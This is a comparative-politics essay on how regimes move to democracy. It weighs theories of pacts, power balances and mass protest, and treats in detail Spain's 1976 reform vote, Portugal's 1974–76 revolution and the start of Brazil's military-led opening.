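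Huntington classifies Poland as an extrication and Hungary as a transaction, if his terms are translated into Share and Mainwaring's, as he does himself. Munck and Leff classify them the other way round. Huntington emphasizes that Hungary's reformers took over a party that was stronger than its opponents. Munck and Leff emphasize the bargaining of 1989, when Poland's communists could still benefit from fear of Soviet intervention, but Hungary's communists, bargaining a few months later, could not.

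A transition's label also depends on when it is said to begin. Huntington dates the start of Brazil's transition to the end of 1973, when the government clearly led. Munck and Leff date it to 1982 because they regard the earlier years as only liberalization. By 1982 the opposition was pressing for more. A transition can also change kind partway through, as Huntington thought South Africa's did when F. W. de Klerk began to negotiate with the main opposition group.

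### What a pact buys, and what it costs

O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that pacts made a lasting democracy more likely. In their account, leaders who make a pact limit the agenda, share the benefits in proportion and exclude outsiders from the negotiations. Army officers, property owners and others who could stop the transition then have less reason to do so. Karl accepted much of this in her 1990 article on Latin America. She wrote that no stable democracy had yet come from a transition in which mass actors took control from the traditional ruling classes, "even momentarily".

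But Karl argued that the same provisions make the new democracy exclusionary. In Venezuela, for instance, the main non-communist parties agreed in 1958 to share government posts whoever won the election, and left the Communists out. Such an arrangement reassures the powerful by putting some of their interests beyond the reach of voters. People excluded from the negotiations, such as the landless, find it hard to win reforms later. In Karl's view, early stability can therefore hinder a fuller democracy.

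Linz and Stepan refine this argument by classifying pacts by their content. Leaders may agree only to dismantle a dictatorship quickly and set an early date for free elections, which excludes nobody. They may accept some undemocratic limits for a short time. Or they may share power among themselves for so long that new groups cannot enter politics, which Linz and Stepan call "exclusionary consociational authoritarianism". The usual example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives divided offices between them from 1958 to 1974. Karl's criticism therefore applies best to pacts that distribute power and have no early end date.

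Munck and Leff's cases suggest that a transition without a bargain can also cause problems later. Argentina's generals were too weak after the Falklands war to impose conditions or write their own constitution, so they brought back the one of 1853, and the opposition parties put off the question of changing it. Once these parties were competing for office, they could not agree on a new one. Czechoslovakia's opposition also put off the constitutional question, which there concerned relations between Czechs and Slovaks, and the country broke up in January 1993. In Brazil and Poland, where the old rulers did bargain, the result was a president facing a fragmented parliament, with 19 parties in Brazil's lower house in 1990 and 29 in Poland's in 1991.

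Munck and Leff thought Hungary had the best start, because the regime and the opposition were both strong enough that they had to agree on the rules before the first free election. They thought Bulgaria had the worst, because a faction of its Communist Party had opened the regime before a serious opposition existed. But Freedom House, an American organization that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties, downgraded Hungary to "partly free" in 2019 while still rating Bulgaria "free". Two countries can't refute an argument about probabilities, but they do weaken this one, which was based on only seven.

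Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* that later governments can remove most traces of a transition, as he thought governments in Spain and Poland had done.

### Unequal power after communism

The theory of pacts implies that democracy comes from a stalemate, because two sides that cannot beat each other will settle for rules that protect the loser. McFaul tested this on the 28 mostly new states that left communism after 1989. He measured the balance of power by each country's first competitive legislative elections, mostly between 1989 and 1992. He coded the balance as favouring the old regime if the old ruling party won more than 60% of the vote, as favouring the challengers if non-communists did, and as even otherwise. He compared these codes with Freedom House's ratings for 2000.

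Democracy came fastest where the challengers were clearly stronger, as in the Baltic states and most of East Central Europe. Where the old rulers were clearly stronger, as in Belarus and four of the Central Asian republics, new dictatorships followed. Outcomes varied most where the two sides were evenly matched. Moldova and Mongolia became electoral democracies, Russia and Ukraine became unstable partial democracies, and Tajikistan had a civil war and then autocracy.

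His explanation is that an even balance of power may lead each side to believe it would win a fight. He says earlier writers missed this because they studied successful transitions and ignored countries such as Angola, where decades of stalemate produced no pact. When one side is much stronger, it writes the rules, so the result depends on its beliefs. Committed democrats create a democracy, and the defeated communists accept it because they cannot resist.

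Poland and Hungary are difficult cases for McFaul because the two sides negotiated first in both countries. He argues that the concessions did not last. Once elections showed how weak the communists were, the winners dictated the rules within months, before the negotiated arrangements could become established.

This account explains well how Poland's bargain unravelled, but it probably understates what the bargain did. The election that revealed the imbalance took place because of the round table, so the measure of power is partly a product of the pact. McFaul also made some judgements in hindsight, coding Albania and Azerbaijan as even because the balance changed soon after their first votes. He does not explain why the strong challengers were democrats, beyond suggesting that they took up the ideology of communism's foreign enemies. He adds two more factors, territorial disputes and closeness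 to the West, to account for the countries that do not fit, but closeness to the West could easily have both strengthened the challengers and helped democracy.

Some scholars doubted that Eastern Europe belonged in the comparison at all. Bunce, in *Should Transitologists be Grounded*, disputed Schmitter and Karl's view that the differences between the regions were variations on a common theme. McFaul's findings give some support to both sides, because his evidence suggests that the southern theories failed in the east, but he could discover this only by comparing the regions.

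### Protest and survival

Huntington claimed in 1984 that lasting democracies "have seldom, if ever, been instituted by mass popular actors". The sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar tested this in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018). According to *Nonviolent Protests and the Formation of Democracies*, in the magazine Contexts, he gathered archival data on 112 new electoral democracies in 80 countries between 1960 and 2010. He counted a regime as a democracy if its leaders had gained power through elections, and as a failed democracy if someone later took power by other means. He also recorded how long unarmed protest had lasted before each democracy began.

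Kadivar used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. It estimates the risk that a democracy that has lasted until a given year will break down in that year, and it can include democracies that had not broken down when the data ended. He found that new democracies that emerged from mass mobilization were more likely to survive than those that emerged without it, and that their chances were better the longer the mobilization had lasted.

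He used South Africa to look for the reason. An unarmed movement that lasts for years has to build organizations, and these later supply leaders for the new government, connect it with ordinary people and restrain it when it oversteps. On this account the benefit comes from the organizations, so a crowd that fills a square for two weeks and goes home should help much less.

Under Kadivar's narrow definition of failure, a government that wins an election and then tilts the rules in its favour may never count as a breakdown, although the country may have become a hybrid regime. *The Long March* (2019), by Kadivar, Adaner Usmani and Benjamin Bradlow, partly deals with this by asking how deep new democracies become. It uses a dataset that separates five dimensions of democratization, according to the Watson Institute's note on the working paper. It finds that the length of unarmed mobilization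 before the transition was one of the most consistent predictors of depth. Its case study is Brazil, the textbook transition from above. Classifying a transition by who opened the regime can therefore hide years of organizing by the regime's opponents.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Best Chance for Democratic Success* (2023), a review of Kadivar's later book, objects that he does not explain why some countries with short mobilizations have had durable democracies for decades and others have not. Czechoslovakia is hard for him to explain. Its opposition forced the communists to give way after about two weeks of rallies, and McFaul still counted the Czech Republic among the region's liberal democracies twelve years later. A statistical tendency allows for exceptions, but McFaul's quickest successes include several countries where mass protest had only just begun. The effect may also vary by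 period. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl and colleagues, 2026) found that the power of mass mobilization to bring about transitions has changed over time. The paper did not study how long democracies last, but its result is a reason to be careful with a single average for 1960 to 2010.

### Countries do not get their transitions at random

Simply comparing how often democracies survive after pacts and after ruptures can mislead badly, because the reasons a country has one or the other may also affect whether its democracy lasts. Suppose that 80% of new democracies survive in rich countries and 40% in poor ones, whatever the kind of transition, and that 75 of 100 pacts but only 25 of 100 ruptures happen in rich countries. Then 70 democracies survive after pacts and only 50 after ruptures, although pacts have no effect on survival.

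Huntington found that transformations took place in well-established military regimes and in countries that had been economically successful, such as Spain, Brazil and Taiwan. Of the 16 military regimes on his list, 13 ended by transformation or transplacement. The other three, in Argentina, Greece and Panama, had all suffered military defeat.

Linz and Stepan argue that the old regime also limits which transitions are possible. A pact among the four actors requires softliners with enough autonomy to negotiate and moderates with an organization and followers. In what they call a sultanistic regime, where the ruler treats the state as his household and officials depend on his favour, neither group exists. Spain in the early 1970s was at the other extreme, with a lively civil society, a working bureaucracy and a functioning economy already in place, so its democrats mainly had to build parties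 and representative institutions. Spain became the model of a successful pact, but it might also have succeeded with another kind of transition.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries with similar incomes and similar old regimes, but they cannot adjust for factors they have not measured. For example, strong unions and churches might sustain a long protest campaign and also protect the democracy that follows, so the campaign's length would predict the democracy's survival without causing it. Kadivar's sample also includes only countries that became democracies. It leaves out movements that protested for years and then lost to the army, so his result does not show that holding out longer improves an opposition's overall chances.

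Some comparisons also cannot be made because the cases do not exist. If Linz and Stepan are right that sultanistic regimes cannot end by a four-sided pact, researchers cannot learn from any amount of data how a pact would have worked out in Haiti or Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania.

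## How did Spain's Francoist parliament come to vote for free elections?

On 18 November 1976 the Cortes, General Franco's parliament, approved a law that would replace it with an elected one. The Cortes had no parties, and its members either were appointed or represented bodies such as municipalities, families and the official unions. Many of them had resisted a much milder reform a few months earlier. The decisive vote came before most of the bargaining with the opposition, although Linz and Stepan's label for Spain, a pacted reform followed by a pacted rupture, suggests bargaining from the start.

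### Arias Navarro's reform

Franco died on 20 November 1975. Juan Carlos, his chosen successor, became king and kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro. The government's main strategist, Manuel Fraga, admired the British model and wanted gradual change, so he proposed separate bills on public meetings, political associations, the criminal code and the constitution.

Pressure from below was strongest in these months. Strikes spread through Madrid's industrial belt and the factory towns around Barcelona, and in March 1976 police killed five people during a strike in Vitoria. Sánchez-Cuenca (2012), in *El cambio político en la transición española*, uses a monthly strike series and a record of almost 2,000 demonstrations that he compiled with Paloma Aguilar. He concludes that by mid-March the regime believed it could keep control of the streets.

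Fraga's bills met resistance inside the regime. On 9 June the Cortes passed a law permitting political associations, with 92 members against and 25 abstaining. The same day the government, fearing defeat, postponed a vote on reforming the criminal code, which still made it a crime to join one. That reform passed in July by 248 to 174, with 57 abstentions, well short of the two-thirds required for a constitutional change. The constitutional bill stalled in the National Council, the leading body of the Movement, the regime's single party. The members who had drafted a favourable report on the bill abstained in the vote on that report after prominent Francoists attacked it.

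*Newsweek* had reported in April that the king thought Arias "an unmitigated disaster", and on 1 July the king asked him to resign. He could choose a replacement only from three names supplied by the Council of the Realm, where hardliners were strong. Its president, Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, who also presided over the Cortes, devised a system of eliminations that got Adolfo Suárez onto the list with 12 of 16 votes, behind two better-known men with 15 and 13. Suárez had been the minister in charge of the Movement, and his appointment dismayed the opposition. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks the surprise was useful because it made clear that Suárez, unlike Arias, whom Juan Carlos had inherited, was the king's own choice, so opposing Suárez meant opposing the king.

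### The Law for Political Reform

Suárez collected four drafts over the summer, then asked Fernández-Miranda for a fifth, which arrived on 23 August. Gutiérrez Carreras (2017), in *Antecedentes de la Ley para la Reforma Política*, disputes the common story that Fernández-Miranda invented the reform alone, and he finds its main elements in earlier proposals. In April, for example, the minister Alfonso Osorio had suggested one short amendment creating a chamber of 350 members elected by universal suffrage.

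The final law had only a few articles. It based democracy on the "sovereign will of the people" and created an elected Congress of 350 deputies and an elected Senate, to which the king could appoint some additional members. The government called it the eighth Fundamental Law, adding it to the seven that served as Franco's constitution.

The reformers needed a two-thirds vote of the Cortes only once. Franco's rules required that vote and then a referendum for any constitutional change, and the new law passed both. But the law allowed the next Cortes to change the constitution by an absolute majority of each chamber, or of the two sitting together if the Senate refused, followed by a referendum.

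The hardliner Blas Piñar argued that the regime's founding Principles were "permanent and unalterable" by their own wording, so no procedure could amend them. Fernando Suárez, who defended the bill and was not related to the prime minister, replied that the Principles ranked no higher than the other Fundamental Laws. José María Fernández de la Vega, another hardliner, complained that Franco had tied everything down against the opposition but not against "those inside", who had now undone the knot.

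Junior officers had overthrown Portugal's dictatorship in 1974, but Spain's army still supported the regime, and Suárez had to win it over. He explained the reform to its commanders on 8 September, and they asked mainly for guarantees of national unity. He was deliberately vague about whether he would legalize the Communist Party. Two weeks later his deputy, General Fernando de Santiago, resigned over the pace of change, and the government replaced him with a more democratic general, Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado.

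### How the government won the vote

The National Council sent back objections that would have gutted the law, including demands for majority voting for both chambers and a ban on amending the monarchy or national unity. The government ignored almost all of them. As *Funcionarios y procuradores en Cortes ante la reforma política de 1976* (2023) explains, the Council's opinion was not binding and everyone took the voters' approval for granted, so success depended on the Cortes.

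Fernández-Miranda arranged a single roll-call vote on the whole bill, so that nobody could reject only parts of it or oppose it anonymously. He also let it be known that the government could end the extension under which the Cortes was sitting. To present the bill, he chose five reformists with links to different Francoist groups. One was Miguel Primo de Rivera, who had voted against the new criminal code in July and whose uncle had founded the Falange, Spain's fascist party. *«Vestir el muñeco»* (2016) treats Fernández-Miranda's tactics as an example of "heresthetic", the political scientist William Riker's word for winning by arranging the choices people face.

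Ministers also met members privately. Suárez later said he had told members that they could play a part in the new system and would not be marginalized. The largest concession was on electoral rules. In October, Fraga and six other leading Francoists had founded a conservative coalition, Alianza Popular, with about 180 sympathizers in the Cortes. They expected to win the coming elections and wanted majority voting, which would weaken the urban left. Their spokesman, Cruz Martínez Esteruelas, threatened to abstain if the Cortes could not vote on his amendments first.

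This was a serious threat, since the bill would have failed if 94 of the members who eventually voted yes had abstained. On the morning of the vote, the government kept proportional representation but agreed to make each province a constituency with a minimum number of seats, and to set a threshold for entering Congress. These rules gave the system a majoritarian tilt. Before offering these concessions, Osorio had the jurist Carlos Ollero check that the opposition parties could accept them.

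The law passed by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions and 34 of the 531 members absent. Of the absent members, 56% represented the official unions, which held only 27% of the seats. Some were at a conference in Panama, and Sánchez-Cuenca suspects that the government had arranged this. The law would have passed even if every absent member had voted no.

### Why the bolder reform did better

Sánchez-Cuenca argues that most members of parliament cared less about the content of the reform than about not being left in the minority. If they had simply preferred small changes to large ones, the king should have replaced Arias with someone more conservative. The members faced Przeworski's tipping problem, in a parliament instead of a junta. Suárez's single bill gave them one point on which to align, which Fraga's many bills had not, and the support of the king and the generals suggested which side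 would win.

Some of the best evidence comes from the memoirs of two former ministers. Laureano López-Rodó recalled a dinner of senior Francoists on 18 September at which most thought they should not fight the government but "save what could be saved". Federico Silva wrote that shortly before the debate he expected no more than 110 votes against.

Sánchez-Cuenca also compared each member's vote in November with the member's earlier position on a hardline protest letter in May, the associations law and the criminal code. He counted members who signed the letter, voted no or abstained as opponents.

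| Earlier measures opposed | For the law in November, or absent | Against, or abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 269 | 3 |
| One | 131 | 5 |
| Two | 39 | 28 |
| Three | 20 | 36 |

The 190 members in the middle column who had opposed at least one earlier measure decided the result. They were much like the 269 consistent supporters in age, seniority and the kind of body they represented, while the 72 who withheld support were clearly different. Military members, for instance, were about 20 percentage points more likely to withhold it. Sánchez-Cuenca infers that the 190 changed their expectations rather than their convictions, though he admits the statistics are not conclusive. The king's backing would also have given members more to lose by voting no, whatever other members did.

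He doubts that ambition explains the result, because only 85 members stood in 1977 for Alianza Popular or for the Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD), the party Suárez came to lead. Twenty-seven of the UCD's 31 won seats, but only 10 of Alianza Popular's 54 did, and Martínez Esteruelas was not among them. Yet members voted in November 1976 on what they expected then, when Alianza Popular was the favourite, and some may have given up on a political career once the party's prospects faded. The total of 37 winners also leaves out senators the king appointed, such as Belén Landáburu, who had helped present the law to the Cortes (Ruiz Franco 2024).

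### Colomer's model of the bargaining

Josep Colomer, a Spanish political scientist, offers another explanation. In his model, the players choose among continuity, reform and rupture. Colomer (1991), in *Transitions by Agreement*, uses their preferences to define hardliners, softliners and the opposition more precisely, and arrives at six groups. Three options can be ranked in six ways:

| First choice | Second | Third | Rough description |
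|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Rupture | Reform | Hardliner who would rather lose than compromise |
| Continuity | Reform | Rupture | Hardliner who will settle for reform |
| Reform | Continuity | Rupture | Softliner who fears rupture most |
| Reform | Rupture | Continuity | Softliner who will not go back |
| Rupture | Reform | Continuity | Opponent who will settle for reform |
| Rupture | Continuity | Reform | Opponent who would rather lose than compromise |

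According to Sánchez-Cuenca, Colomer holds that Suárez succeeded because he was in contact with the opposition and could threaten to join it in a rupture if the Cortes rejected reform. Arias had no such contacts, so he could not make that threat. In this argument, the Cortes first accepts or rejects the reform bill, and after a rejection Suárez chooses between continuity and rupture. A member in the second row of the table accepts the bill if he believes that Suárez belongs in the fourth row, because rejection would then bring rupture, the member's worst outcome. If he thinks Suárez belongs in the third row, he rejects the bill and keeps the regime. A member in the first row rejects it either way.

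Sánchez-Cuenca replies that Suárez belonged in the third row, since he and the king were determined to avoid any legal break. Sánchez-Cuenca finds no sign that Suárez threatened such a break in the debate or the weeks before it. The opposition was not a plausible partner either, since it had called a general strike for 12 November and rejected the bill as imposed from above.

Sánchez-Cuenca is probably right about Suárez, but the threat did not have to come from Suárez. Sánchez-Cuenca himself writes that many Francoists had begun to fear that a second failed reform would cause a crisis in which rupture was no longer remote. Members who believed this had the same reason to accept the reform as in Colomer's version.

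The two accounts are closer in other respects. Colomer distinguishes agreed reform within the ruling bloc, a controlled opening to the opposition, and sudden collapse, and the November 1976 vote fits the first well. In *La incertidumbre de la democracia*, Colomer also argues that negotiated transitions need few or weak "maximalists", the people in the first and last rows, and only 59 members voted no.

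### From the referendum to the constitution

The main opposition parties asked voters to abstain in the referendum of 15 December 1976, but turnout was 77.4% and 94.2% voted yes. In the Basque Country, where opposition to the reform was much stronger, turnout was only 53.9%.

Suárez legalized the Communist Party on 9 April 1977. The navy minister resigned, and the army's senior council declared its revulsion but accepted the decision out of discipline. The party in turn accepted the monarchy and the flag.

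In the election of 15 June 1977, the UCD came first with 34% of the vote and 165 seats, ahead of the Socialists with 29% and 118. The Communists won 9% and Alianza Popular 8%. The left and the right each won about 43% of the vote, and neither could write a constitution alone.

Sánchez-Cuenca dates the start of consensus to this point. In October 1977, with inflation above 25%, the main parties signed the Moncloa Pacts, which tied wage increases to forecast inflation instead of the higher past rate. In return, the government promised tax reform and more social spending. The Communists, whose allies led the largest union federation, supported the deal. The same parliament passed an amnesty that also covered the old regime's officials. A drafting committee that included both Fraga and a Communist then wrote the constitution, which about 88% of voters approved on 6 December 1978.

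### Leaders or protesters?

Before June 1977, Spain's transition was only partly the settlement among leaders that many accounts describe. The regime wrote the reform alone, and Suárez refused to negotiate its contents because, he said, the opposition had no mandate. But the opposition's likely reaction limited what the government could offer Alianza Popular, as the message through Ollero on 18 November shows.

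Vidal Prado, in *The Spanish Nation in the Political Transition to Democracy*, instead credits the public, arguing that society drove the change and politicians channelled it. Sánchez-Cuenca agrees that protest was crucial, because it set reformists against hardliners and made some reform unavoidable, but his figures do not suggest that it decided which reform passed. Strikes and demonstrations were less frequent between June and November 1976 than in the first quarter of the year, with no marked change of trend, yet the attitude of the Cortes changed completely. The general strike of 12 November was the largest mobilization since Franco's death but came nowhere near paralysing the country.

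The memoirs he quotes also support this view, since they focus on the generals, the coming elections and other members' votes. But Francoists had little reason to credit strikers, so their memoirs are not neutral evidence. The strikes of early 1976 may also have convinced members that the old system could not last, and members could have kept that belief after the strikes faded. The evidence that protest helped cause the opening is stronger than the evidence that it shaped the terms.

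### The hardliners in 1981

The hardliners had lost in the Cortes, and voters gave them little support. In the 1979 election Piñar's far-right alliance won one seat, his own. They still had sympathizers in the army, where many officers resented the legalization of the Communists, regional self-government and the killings by the Basque separatist group ETA.

On 23 February 1981, as Congress voted on a new prime minister, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards seized the chamber. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, but most other regional commanders waited. The plotters disagreed about their aims. By most accounts, General Alfonso Armada proposed to lead a government that included Socialists and Communists, and Tejero refused to let him put this to the deputies. The coup collapsed after the king condemned it on television, and Tejero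 surrendered on 24 February.

Some of the officers who obeyed the king on the night of the 1981 coup attempt had little liking for the constitution. In his testament, Franco had asked Spaniards to give Juan Carlos the same loyalty they had given him. That loyalty had helped Suárez in the Cortes in 1976, and it also worked against the coup plotters.

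## What happened in Portugal, where junior officers struck first?

On 25 April 1974, Portuguese captains and majors overthrew a civilian dictatorship without orders from their generals. The dictatorship, which its founder António de Oliveira Salazar called the New State, was the oldest in Europe. Its leaders had made no deal with the opposition. Bargaining came after the coup, between the political parties and the officers who had carried it out. In Spain, by contrast, civilians inside the regime designed the change and the army tolerated it.

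### Why the captains rebelled

Salazar fell ill in 1968, and his successor, Marcelo Caetano, started out as something like a softliner. According to Costa Pinto's *Authoritarian Legacies, Transitional Justice and State Crisis in Portugal's Democratization* (2005), he relaxed the regime for about two years and then stopped as the war in Africa got worse. Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau since 1961, and Caetano's opening never extended to the colonies. The opening left behind a "liberal wing" of dissidents who had hoped for more. In *Transições para a democracia*, Linz (1990) cites Caetano as a reformer whose half-measures ended in a more radical opposition, and thinks Spain could have gone the same way under Arias Navarro.

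The war fell hardest on the captains, who commanded companies in the field and served repeated tours in Africa. By 1973 the army was so short of officers that the government offered conscripts with combat experience a quick route into the career corps, with seniority that could put them ahead of academy graduates. The historian Skorzynski writes that the younger officers first rebelled over their own treatment and only later set out to end the wars. In September 1973 they formed the Captains' Movement, which grew into the Armed Forces Movement (MFA in Portuguese). Defense.info's *The Pivot* reports that on the day of the coup Caetano had meant to decide on a pay rise for all officers. The raise would probably have come too late, since the captains now wanted a different government.

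Senior officers were also divided. In February 1974 General António de Spínola, deputy chief of the general staff, published a book arguing that Portugal could not win in Africa by force. Caetano dismissed him and his superior, General Francisco da Costa Gomes, in March, after both stayed away from a ceremony where senior officers pledged loyalty. But neither general had started a political opening or commanded the junior officers' plot.

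### From coup to revolution

The coup succeeded in less than twelve hours. The officers had told people over the radio to stay at home, but hundreds of thousands came out in Lisbon and Oporto to welcome the soldiers, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Caetano, besieged in a Lisbon barracks, insisted on surrendering to Spínola so that power would not pass to the crowds. The captains made Spínola head of a junta, and he became president. In their programme, the captains promised elections for a constituent assembly within a year.

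Most of the plotters had modest aims. Maxwell, in *The Transition in Portugal*, thinks they wanted to bring the country into line with the democracies of western Europe. The crowds quickly went further, taking over official unions and town halls and demanding that supporters of the old regime lose their jobs. Costa Pinto reports that such purges ranked third among the demands in a group of 149 labour disputes that May.

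Durán Muñoz (1999), in *State dynamism and multidimensionality*, counted 958 urban labour conflicts between the coup and November 1975. In 545 of them, workers went beyond strikes and demonstrations: they occupied firms, ran them and sold the products, or barred managers from the building and sometimes held them inside. He found that police or soldiers intervened in only 25 conflicts and used coercion in only 10. In Spain, police were still breaking up protests with tear gas and sometimes live fire, and workers kept to the methods the regime had tolerated in Franco's last years.

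Durán Muñoz argues that Portuguese workers became radical because they saw a chance that radical action would succeed, not because their goals had changed. The institutions that should have stopped them disagreed with one another, and it was unclear which had final authority. The new authorities also distrusted police forces that had served the dictatorship, and they may have thought repression would do them more harm than tolerance. Costa Pinto also argues that the crisis of the state came first and made the radical protests possible.

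### Spínola's fall and the March 1975 turn

Spínola wanted a strong presidency and a slow settlement that would keep the colonies tied to Portugal, while the captains wanted to withdraw. Costa Pinto sees this quarrel as the reason the MFA stayed in politics after the coup. The first prime minister resigned in July 1974, and Vasco Gonçalves, an MFA officer close to the Communists, replaced him. Spínola resigned in September, and Costa Gomes became president.

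The MFA then divided over how to use its power. *A pacted transition?* (Castaño, 2024) distinguishes officers who wanted to deepen the revolution from those who wanted a pluralist democracy. By the end of 1974 the revolutionary officers were asking for military seats in the constituent assembly. The pluralist officers opposed this but accepted that the MFA should keep some influence. Both groups were open to a written agreement between the MFA and the parties, and in February 1975 the military gave the parties a list of 14 points.

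On 11 March Spínola's supporters attempted a coup, which failed within hours. At a meeting that night, later known as the "Wild Assembly", the MFA set up a Council of the Revolution. Most of the officers present also wanted to cancel the election or postpone it indefinitely, and only Costa Gomes's strong opposition prevented this. The government nationalized the banks and insurance companies and then much of industry, and landless labourers seized the great estates of the south.

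### A pact to save an election

The parties had been preparing to negotiate over the 14 points, but after 11 March they feared there would be no election at all, so they accepted nearly everything. The pact they signed on 11 April 1975 gave the Council power over the president and the government, and had an assembly of the MFA elect the president jointly with parliament. The constituent assembly would therefore have to write a constitution whose main features the officers had already chosen.

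In return, the parties got the election, held on the first anniversary of the coup. Revolutionary officers campaigned for blank ballots, but only 7% of the votes were blank or spoiled. The Socialists won about 38%, the centre-right Popular Democrats 26%, the Communists 12.5% and the conservative CDS just under 8%. Castaño counts 72% for the parties that wanted a pluralist and representative democracy.

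The election result did not change the government, but it gave the MFA's pluralist officers a claim to electoral support that the rival faction could not match. They still could not rewrite the pact within months, as the winners of the first elections in Poland and Hungary later did, because many of the losers commanded troops.

In July the revolutionary officers tried to bypass the elected constituent assembly. The MFA's own assembly approved a plan for a pyramid of local committees and popular assemblies. The Socialists left the government, the Popular Democrats followed, and both held large rallies against Gonçalves. In the north, where small farmers owned their land and the Catholic Church was strong, crowds attacked Communist offices. Maxwell credits this rising with blocking the revolution's momentum. He also describes the army disintegrating into "would-be Soviets and debating societies".

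Gonçalves lost his post in September. On 25 November paratroopers rebelled against the new government, and pluralist officers under Colonel António Ramalho Eanes defeated them. Durán Muñoz calls the paratroopers' action a left-wing putsch, while Costa Pinto calls the response a counter-coup that its leaders had organized. Both descriptions may be right, since Eanes's group had already prepared a plan and used it when the paratroopers rebelled.

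The winners then negotiated a second pact, in February 1976, which let voters elect the president directly and abolished the MFA's assembly. The Council of the Revolution survived with reserved powers, including a say on whether laws were constitutional and authority over military legislation. The constitution approved on 2 April committed Portugal to becoming a "classless society", as Tappi and Tébar note. Eanes won the presidential election in June and was simultaneously head of state, chief of the general staff and president of the Council.

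Castaño argues that Eanes used this concentration of offices to bring the army under civilian authority. He also identifies three later pacts: one between the parties and the military on electing the first president, one between the Socialists and Eanes on his re-election, and one among three of the four largest parties on revising the constitution. That revision, in 1982, abolished the Council. Castaño dates the end of the transition to 1982 because until then unelected officers held broad powers over the elected institutions. Many political scientists date it to 1976, when Portugal had a constitution and an elected government.

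### Was this a split within the regime?

On a strict reading, the captains' revolt does not fit O'Donnell and Schmitter's thesis that transitions begin with a split in the regime, because the captains commanded companies and had no say in who governed or how.

The quarrel between Caetano and generals like Spínola can't have started the revolt, because the Captains' Movement was already five months old when Spínola published his book. This counts against a possible defence of the thesis, that the captains only exploited a division higher up. The quarrel may have persuaded some officers that the government was finished and others that nobody would fight for it.

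Another answer is to count the army as part of the regime, which makes Portugal fit the thesis easily. Portugal also fits the reasoning behind the thesis, because civilian opponents had never managed to remove the dictatorship while the army obeyed it. But this version is very hard to refute, since any mutiny would count as a division within the regime. The only counterexample would be a crowd or a guerrilla army that defeated loyal troops.

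Robert Fishman's distinction between regime and state, in *Rethinking State and Regime* (1990), is a better way to describe the case. The regime is the way a country organizes power at the top and its relations with society, and the state is the more permanent machinery of administration and coercion. Linz reports three routes that follow from this distinction. In Spain, part of the regime's political class led the change, while state institutions such as the army were passive or even hostile. In Greece, the armed forces acted against the colonels' regime. In Portugal, the state itself broke apart, and a segment of the army brought the regime down.

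The distinction between state and regime helps explain why Portugal had a social revolution and Spain did not, which the division between softliners and hardliners cannot explain. Suárez inherited a police force and an army that obeyed orders. Portugal's new rulers lacked such forces because officers had broken the chain of command to take power and others kept breaking it. But the distinction is not enough by itself, since soldiers also ended the dictatorship in Greece and no revolution followed. Castaño explains that Greek commanders maintained discipline while the Portuguese lost it. So it also matters whether the army acts as a body or against its own hierarchy.

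Fishman also contrasts crises of failure with crises of historical obsolescence. Portugal's regime failed at a war it would not give up, while Spain's had outlived the conditions that produced it. A regime that has failed this way has less to offer in a negotiation, which may partly explain why nobody bargained with Caetano before he went into exile in Brazil.

The four actors are easier to recognize in 1975 than in 1974, because by then the MFA was the incumbent. Its pluralist officers resembled softliners, since they accepted that elections should decide who governed and wanted guarantees for the military. They allied with the Socialists and the centre-right against colleagues who were ready to override the vote. The 1976 pact gave guarantees to the men who had overthrown the dictatorship but none to the dictatorship's own officials. Geddes's argument about officers also fits this period,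 because governing split the army almost at once, and most of its factions eventually preferred returning to the barracks to fighting each other.

### Did the revolution make a more inclusive democracy?

Fishman has since argued that the revolution left Portugal with a democracy better than Spain's in depth, his term for how far poor and marginal people count in politics. Fishman (2023), in *Portugal before and after democracy*, gives a cultural explanation. For a year and a half, soldiers defied officers, workers ran factories and street protests changed government policy. In his account, this experience led Portuguese politicians to regard protest as a normal part of democracy, while Spain's leaders, who had feared a coup, learned to keep parliamentary politics separate from street protest.

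His best example is from 2012, during the austerity that accompanied Portugal's international bailout. The government planned to raise workers' social security contributions and cut employers' contributions, but dropped the plan after huge demonstrations. Inequality fell slightly in Portugal during the crisis, while it rose in many other countries. He also points to women's employment, which had passed the European average by 1974, and to Portugal's 2018 PISA results, which were the best in southern Europe on several measures. Fishman and Cabral (2016), in *Socio-historical foundations of citizenship practice*, add a survey of twenty countries in which Portugal was a world leader in public participation online.

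Paris (2020), reviewing Fishman's book *Democratic Practice*, accepts its central point that Portugal's political system is more open to protest than Spain's, which other researchers have supported, but thinks Fishman takes it too far. The two welfare states are more alike than different, and Portugal still has low wages and high income inequality. Spain has moved faster in electing women to parliament and appointing them as ministers. Paris also cites research finding that the strikes and marches of the bailout years did little to reverse austerity overall, and he thinks Fishman gives too little weight to other influences, such as the Constitutional Court.

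The timing is also a problem, because by Paris's account Fishman finds stable differences between Portugal and Spain only from the 1990s. He explains the delay by saying that nationalized industry eased the pressure to build a welfare state until the government began privatizing in 1989. That is plausible, but many other things could have caused the differences over those fifteen years. For example, both countries joined the European Community in 1986, when Spain was richer. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these causes.

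The revolution's effects also varied within Portugal. *Long-Term Effects*, a 2017 study of welfare organizations, neighbourhood associations and unions, finds that much depended on the dictatorship's institutions. It argues that where these had been more inclusive, a more pluralistic opposition had developed, and its leaders were more willing to empower civil society once in power. If that is right, part of what Fishman credits to the revolution began under Salazar and Caetano.

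## How far did Brazil's generals control the opening they began?

Brazil's armed forces seized power in 1964 and governed for twenty-one years under five generals. The fourth, Ernesto Geisel, took office in March 1974 and promised a slow, gradual and secure relaxation. The fifth, João Figueiredo, handed power to civilians in March 1985, but an opposition candidate had won the presidency that January, which the generals had not planned.

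Geisel could open the regime through elections because it had never abolished them. Pitts writes in *Until the Storm Passes* that the generals closed Congress three times, for eleven and a half months in all, but kept holding elections for nearly every office. Only two parties were legal: ARENA, which supported the government, and the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB), a tolerated opposition. An electoral college formally elected the president, but until 1985 it ratified the generals' choice.

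### A president against his own security services

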